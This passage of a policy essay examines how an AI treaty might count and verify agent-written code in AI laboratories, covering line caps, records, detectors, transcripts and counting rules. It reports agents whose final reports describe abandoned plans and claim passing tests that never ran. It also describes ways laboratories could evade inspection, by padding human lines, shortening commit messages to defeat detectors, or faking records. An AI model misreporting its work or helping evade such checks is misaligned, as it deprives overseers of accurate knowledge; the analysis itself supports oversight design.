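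A much lower cap would not necessarily help. To get down to 50 per cent, the laboratory could give up B as well as the refactoring. That would leave only A and C, where 120 of the 240 lines are from AI. The agent's new training method would be the last of the agents' work that the laboratory had to give up, because it is so short.

The laboratory could also keep all four changes and add lines that count as human. The number it needs is:

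lines to add = (lines from AI ÷ cap) − total lines

For a cap of 80 per cent, this is 3,970 ÷ 0.8 − 4,240, or about 723 lines. An employee could reach that with a long settings file. If the treaty did not exclude generated files, an ordinary program could write the file in a second and the employee could commit it.

Bulk code from agents has the opposite effect and raises the AI share. The news site The Decoder describes two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that took turns as developer and reviewer while converting about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from one machine-learning library to another. If the invented laboratory added a conversion of that size to its week, the AI share would rise to 13,970 of 14,240 lines, or 98 per cent, and C would fall from 0.9 per cent of the lines to 0.3 per cent. Apart from the conversion, which somebody had asked for, the laboratory's research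 would be no more automated than before.

A cap could therefore discourage work that regulators want. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. A laboratory near its cap would have good reason to postpone such fixes and save its allowance for changes like C.

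Counting decisions doesn't remove this problem if the treaty still uses a percentage. Suppose agents may choose no more than a fifth of a laboratory's changes. In the invented week, the agent chose one of four, or 25 per cent, so the laboratory breaks the rule. If the researcher asks for two more trivial refactorings, the agent's share falls to one of six, or 17 per cent, and the laboratory complies without giving up anything.

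The more reliable limit is a fixed number, possibly zero, of changes to training methods that agents may choose in a year. C then counts as one, however many other changes the laboratory merges. But an agent could bundle three ideas into one proposal, so the drafters would have to define a single change. A limit that is strict for a large company might also never affect a small one, so they might need to set different limits for laboratories with different amounts of computing power.

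The choice between counting lines and counting decisions would already matter for Anthropic. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code but leads only about a quarter of its research and development, so the company would be well over a 50 per cent cap measured by lines and well under one measured by work led.

### When the unit makes no difference

The unit would not matter under a total ban on using agents for research code. An inspector would only have to show that an agent took part, not how much of the code it wrote. B, C and D would be illegal. A uses autocomplete, which is not an agent, so it would be legal unless the ban covered every kind of AI.

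A total ban on use forbids more than setting any one measure to zero. A treaty that bars agents from making planning decisions still lets them write B and carry out D. A treaty that bars them from writing any lines still lets them suggest the idea behind C, as long as a person types the code. Only a ban on use makes the choice of measure irrelevant, and it would also rule out the 800 fixes and the two-hour search for the faulty setting.

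The unit would also stop mattering if agents chose each experiment, wrote the code, judged the results and merged the changes, because every line, commit and decision would be theirs. The responsible-human rule would be the exception, because a laboratory could still put an employee's name on all of it.

Laboratories are now somewhere between these extremes, and the measures will not all reach 100 per cent together. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. Many of its staff think the two are already roughly equal. When people stop writing code, the share of lines written by agents will be close to 100 per cent, whether people choose every experiment in a laboratory or none. A cap based on lines would then treat both kinds of laboratory alike, although a count of decisions would still distinguish them.

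That could happen while governments are still negotiating, so a treaty that counts lines would need a way to change its unit, similar to the power to revise definitions in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

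## What inspectors could establish from the records

An inspector will usually see a change months after the laboratory merged it, when the people who worked on it may have forgotten the details or left the company. The inspector therefore depends on records that people or software made at the time, and each definition of agent-authored code requires a different kind of record.

| Attribution unit | Record needed | Who or what creates it | What remains without it |
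|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Provenance record with line ranges | Editing tools, as people and agents work | Diffs, which show what changed but not who typed it |
| Commit | Label, such as a trailer | The agent or the person who commits | Account names, branch names and the style of the commit message |
| Decision | Session transcripts, and notes of decisions made elsewhere | The agent's software for transcripts, staff for notes | Pull request discussions and people's memories |

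Line records are the hardest to replace. If someone forgets a commit label, an inspector may still find the agent's session from that afternoon. But if no tool saved the agent's draft of the geometry filter, nobody can work out later which lines the researcher rewrote. Transcripts take little effort because the agent's software writes them anyway, but they don't include any planning that people do outside a session.

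The laboratory makes and stores all these records, so inspectors need ways to check them. Scher suggests that laboratories keep an auditable record of code changes, meeting notes and computing workloads, and give inspectors selected parts on request. Laboratories would probably accept this more readily than full-time auditors, but it gives weaker evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. States declare relevant activities, and inspectors can consult a facility's records and interview its staff.

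Scher also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code. The signatures would show that nobody had altered an entry since it was signed, but not that the entry was true. To check whether it was true, an inspector has to compare records from different sources. If the computing logs show 200 training runs and the transcripts and notes account for only 120, the inspector can ask who launched the other 80.

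### Detecting agents' commits without labels

When labels are missing, an inspector could try to recognise an agent's work from its content. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent or Human?* on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They identified agents' commits by signatures similar to AIDev's, such as account names and co-author credits. They counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI help and didn't come from an ordinary bot. They then removed the signatures, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on the others.

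Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, the best detector picked out the agent's 86 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It did much worse at labelling individual commits. It found about half of the agents' commits, and only a third of the commits it flagged were agents'. Agents made 5.9 per cent of the commits in the test. In a typical thousand commits, the detector would flag 88, of which 29 would be agents' and 59 human.

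The detector would have the opposite problem at an AI laboratory. If agents made 800 of every 1,000 commits there and the error rates were the same as on GitHub, about 97 per cent of the commits it flagged would be agents'. But it would miss about 400 of the 800, so roughly two-thirds of the commits it classified as human would be agents' work. An inspector could use it to find some unlabelled agent commits, but not to confirm a laboratory's claim that people made the rest.

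Most of the evidence comes from the commit message rather than the code. In the typical repository, the median message from Claude Code has 73 words and the median human message has 10. When Horikawa and colleagues gave the detector only the code changes, its ranking score fell from 86 to 72 per cent. When they compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the score was 60 per cent even with the messages included. A laboratory that asked its agents to write short messages, perhaps only to save staff time, would remove much of the evidence the detector uses.

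Detectors also do badly on agents missing from their training data. When trained without Claude Code, the same kind of detector ranked Claude's commits barely better than chance, at 52 per cent. A detector based on measurements such as message length reached 70 per cent, but with the cut-off chosen for agents in the training data, it caught only 0.5 per cent of Claude's commits. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because laboratories use internal models whose work outsiders have never seen.

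A detector's accuracy can change over time, even for a familiar agent. One trained on commits from June 2025 scored 83 per cent on Copilot's commits in July 2025, 61 per cent in May 2026 and 78 per cent in August 2026. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that the standard phrases in Copilot's messages became rarer and then returned.

The study has no category for commits that mix human and agent work. If the researcher corrects an agent's draft and commits the result, the study counts it as the agent's if it has a recognised signature and as human if it has no sign of AI. Even a perfect detector trained on these labels would predict only whether a commit had carried a signature, not how the researcher and the agent had divided the work. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help people choose which commits to review, but cannot replace attribution recorded when the commit is made.

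Results for whole pull requests look better. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) distinguished agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The test used a balanced sample, which avoids the problem of rare agent commits, and a pull request contains more text than a commit. But here too, the descriptions and commit messages provided nearly all the evidence, and the code added very little.

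Ghaleb also found that at least 5 per cent of the supposedly human pull requests disclosed help from an agent. The proportion that had such help is probably higher, since not everyone discloses it. Researchers therefore train and test their detectors partly on mislabelled pull requests.

People can also fail to recognise model-written code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, an early laboratory study, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 participants, 24 of them students, to repair faulty Java code written by Copilot. They told half the participants where the code came from. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised a model wrote it.

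The study is weak evidence of what an inspector could do today, because the models have changed and the participants were looking for bugs rather than signs of AI. But participants who knew the code's origin fixed 58 per cent of the bugs, compared with 45 per cent for the others. Labels may therefore help inspectors find faults as well as count agents' work.

### Detecting code that a person has edited

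To identify the edited draft of the geometry filter, an inspector would need a detector that can recognise machine-written code after a person has changed it. Some detectors have a mixed category, but it usually covers other cases. *CoDet-M4* (2025) defines mixed code as code that a person began and a model completed, filled in or rewrote. In most of its errors, the detector confused this mixed code with code written entirely by a model. *AICD Bench* (2026) defines its mixed category in much the same way, and adds another for machine code designed to look human. Neither definition covers the edited draft, which a model began and a person corrected, so an inspector cannot use the papers' error rates to estimate how often a detector would recognise it.

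*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) comes closer, since it considers machine-written code in which someone has renamed variables or adjusted the structure, much as the researcher did. It found that existing detectors performed poorly on such code, and that training on altered examples made a detector considerably more accurate. The improved detector is meant to identify the altered code as a model's, which would suit a rule that covers any code an agent drafted, but not one that credits the researcher for her corrections.

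Even the simpler task of distinguishing human-written from machine-generated code is still difficult. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) describes an entry that placed sixth of 81 teams on this task, with an average F1 score of 0.737 across the two categories.

*From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes two further problems with mixed files. Many detectors give one verdict for a whole file, which can't be right if the file has two authors. A model that writes inside a person's file also imitates the names and layout around it, so its passage looks less like machine code than a file it wrote alone. *From Tokens to Files* therefore classifies individual lines and blocks. This is more promising for a line-based treaty, but its method was trained on examples in which a model continued human code or filled a gap in it. Two digits also have no style, so no analysis of style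 could show who changed a setting from 60 to 95.

### What transcripts add

Inspectors can learn some things from session transcripts that they cannot learn from the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public collection with line-by-line attribution. The collection comes from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves their sessions with agents and links them to commits. By September 2026, the collection had nearly 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

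Agents wrote at least 99 per cent of the committed lines in 41 per cent of the sessions, and people wrote all of them in 25 per cent. Both contributed in the remaining 34 per cent. Transcripts matter even when people wrote every line, because the agent may have explained the existing code or found the bug that the person fixed. A line count would not include this help.

Transcripts also show when people rejected an agent's work. Users deleted about 30 per cent of the code that agents produced, and in Claude Code sessions they interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. An inspector could use this evidence to judge whether a person was directing the work.

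Transcripts can be hard to match to the code. Baumann and colleagues could link only 47.7 per cent of sessions unambiguously to committed lines, because one session may lead to several commits and several sessions may contribute to one. People also delete an agent's code and rewrite it elsewhere. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and, in eight cases, found the same or similar code elsewhere in the commit. A line record might credit the person with that code.

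Entire also doesn't save a session if the developer abandons all the agent's work. This is a large gap for research, because most experiments fail. A treaty should require laboratories to keep every session, whether or not it leads to a commit.

In *Between the Commits*, Leith traced code further back than most records allow. One of his tools finds the commit where each block of code first appeared, even after an agent has moved part of a file. The transcript then shows what led to the commit, such as an instruction, a failed test or a review of the existing code. Two AI models separately sorted the commits by cause and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. This is encouraging for attribution by decision, but the categories describe why a change happened, not who chose it.

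Leith documented this one project unusually well, but the records still had gaps. He could check only 105 cases of code generation for errors that Claude fixed before committing, partly because some records were missing. Other events were recorded but ambiguous. If a test failed and then passed after Claude edited the code, Claude might have fixed a real bug, or it might have broken the code deliberately beforehand to check that the test worked. The logged commands and results look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the surrounding conversation to tell them apart.

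### Why summaries are a poor substitute

Agents' own summaries can omit most of what the agents did, which matters because nobody could read every transcript from a large laboratory and inspectors might rely on the summaries instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their action logs in more than 5,000 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9 per cent of the actions.

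A short report could still be useful if it included the important decisions. But the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to describe the plan instead of the work. If a researcher approved a plan to remove duplicate problems and the agent reweighted them instead, an inspector who read only the report might credit her with a choice she never made. In some reports, agents also claimed results without having done the work. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test runs.

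Bhave and colleagues' AI-written log summaries also obscured some of the agent's decisions, and they suggest telling the agent to preserve the important ones. But their agents sometimes overlooked written instructions during long sessions, so Bhave and colleagues consider it more reliable for a program to copy the raw log automatically with each commit. Because raw logs take up a lot of space, they propose keeping recent ones in full and simplifying or compressing older ones. A treaty would have to prohibit simplifying a log until inspectors had finished with the period it covers.

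Inspectors could use another AI model to check the reports against the logs, but they would have to test the model carefully. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to check claims that simple matching could not settle. In a sample of 99, the model classed 67 per cent as supported by the log, while a person who read the same logs classed 36 per cent as supported, and the model's errors were mostly in the agent's favour.

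Even complete logs show what the agent did and what it told the user, but often not why it chose one approach over another. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any of the model's reasoning, usually in a very short form. Logs may also leave out what the approver looked at. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that even when the tests pass and a person reviews the diff, the record may not establish whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

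### Presuming that an agent wrote the code

Since some records will always be missing or unclear, a treaty has to say how to classify code whose authorship is in doubt. It could extend the idea of treating unlabelled commits as agents' work into a general presumption: "Code counts as agent-authored unless records made at the time show that a person wrote it." The laboratory would then have to prove human authorship, much as tax authorities expect taxpayers to produce receipts for deductions.

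The presumption is reasonable because the laboratory controls the tools and can make good records far more easily than an inspector can reconstruct them. It could also apply to lines of code without provenance data and to experiments with no record of who proposed them.

For an honest laboratory, though, the presumption might usually be wrong. Suppose agents make 800 changes and people make 200. The agents' software logs 99 per cent of the agents' changes, but nothing records what people do in an ordinary editor. Of the 208 changes without a log, 200 would be human. The presumption would attribute all 208 to agents and raise their share of changes from 80 to 100 per cent.

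To avoid this, the laboratory would also have to record human work. Researchers would have to write dated notes of their ideas before giving them to an agent, and use editors that log their typing. Many would find this intrusive, and privacy law might limit it in some countries. The burden would be greatest for people who use agents least, since they have the fewest automatic records. Even a full record of typing shows only that a person entered the text, not that she composed it.

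Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in which the presumption could produce an unfair result. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI tools had provided only autocomplete. The commits had no agent signature, and the available evidence could not settle whether the contributor's account was true. The contributor would lose under the presumption and win under the opposite one, whether or not the account was true.

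How much a lost record matters also depends on the limit. Suppose a laboratory records both agents' and people's work, and people make 300 of its 1,000 changes. If it loses the records for 30 of those 300, the share attributed to agents rises from 70 to 73 per cent, which matters only if the laboratory is close to a cap. But if the treaty forbids agents from proposing any change to the training methods, one lost record could put the laboratory in breach. The drafters could let the laboratory use other evidence, such as emails and interviews, and allow a small number of unexplained changes each year. They should also exempt code written before the treaty took effect, because most of it will have no provenance record.

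A presumption works better against carelessness than against fraud, because a laboratory that intended to deceive inspectors could also create false records. Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects.

### Using a counting rule

A treaty can also make the doubtful facts irrelevant. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties counted the warheads mounted on each missile, but they counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead regardless of its load, even though a B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

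Both sides knew this number was wrong. But bombers did not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would have given a figure near zero, while counting the weapons they could carry would have given a very high one. With a fixed number per bomber, inspectors only had to count the bombers.

An AI treaty could count each merged change as one agent-authored change if an agent took part, however much the agent did. This is close to labelling any AI involvement, and both spare inspectors from judging how much the agent contributed. Unlike a presumption, this rule would apply even if a laboratory had complete records proving that a person wrote most of the change.

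For honest laboratories, the main drawback of counting all code that an agent took part in producing is that the count would include code written mostly by people. A researcher who writes 990 lines and lets an agent correct ten would add as much to the count as an agent that wrote all 1,000. If taking part included giving advice, the count would also cover the quarter of SWE-chat sessions in which people wrote all the committed code. Researchers would then have a reason not to ask an agent to check their work for bugs, which might make the code worse.

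Like other counts of changes, the rule would also reward a laboratory for combining its changes, just as New START let a country assign more weapons to a bomber without raising its count. An honest laboratory that merged its work in small steps, which are easier to review, would have a higher count than one that merged the same work in bulk. Counting experiments above a certain size might reduce this problem, because a laboratory that tested ten ideas in one experiment would struggle to tell which had helped.

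Bombers are also much easier to count than agents' changes, because they are large and few, and satellites can see them at their bases. The rule for code would still need a reliable record of whether an agent took part, which detectors can't provide. The drafters could combine the two approaches by presuming that an agent took part unless the records show otherwise, and counting every such change as one agent change. Inspectors would then have a clear answer for every change, but an honest laboratory would have to document its purely human work and would get no credit for the human part of anything else.
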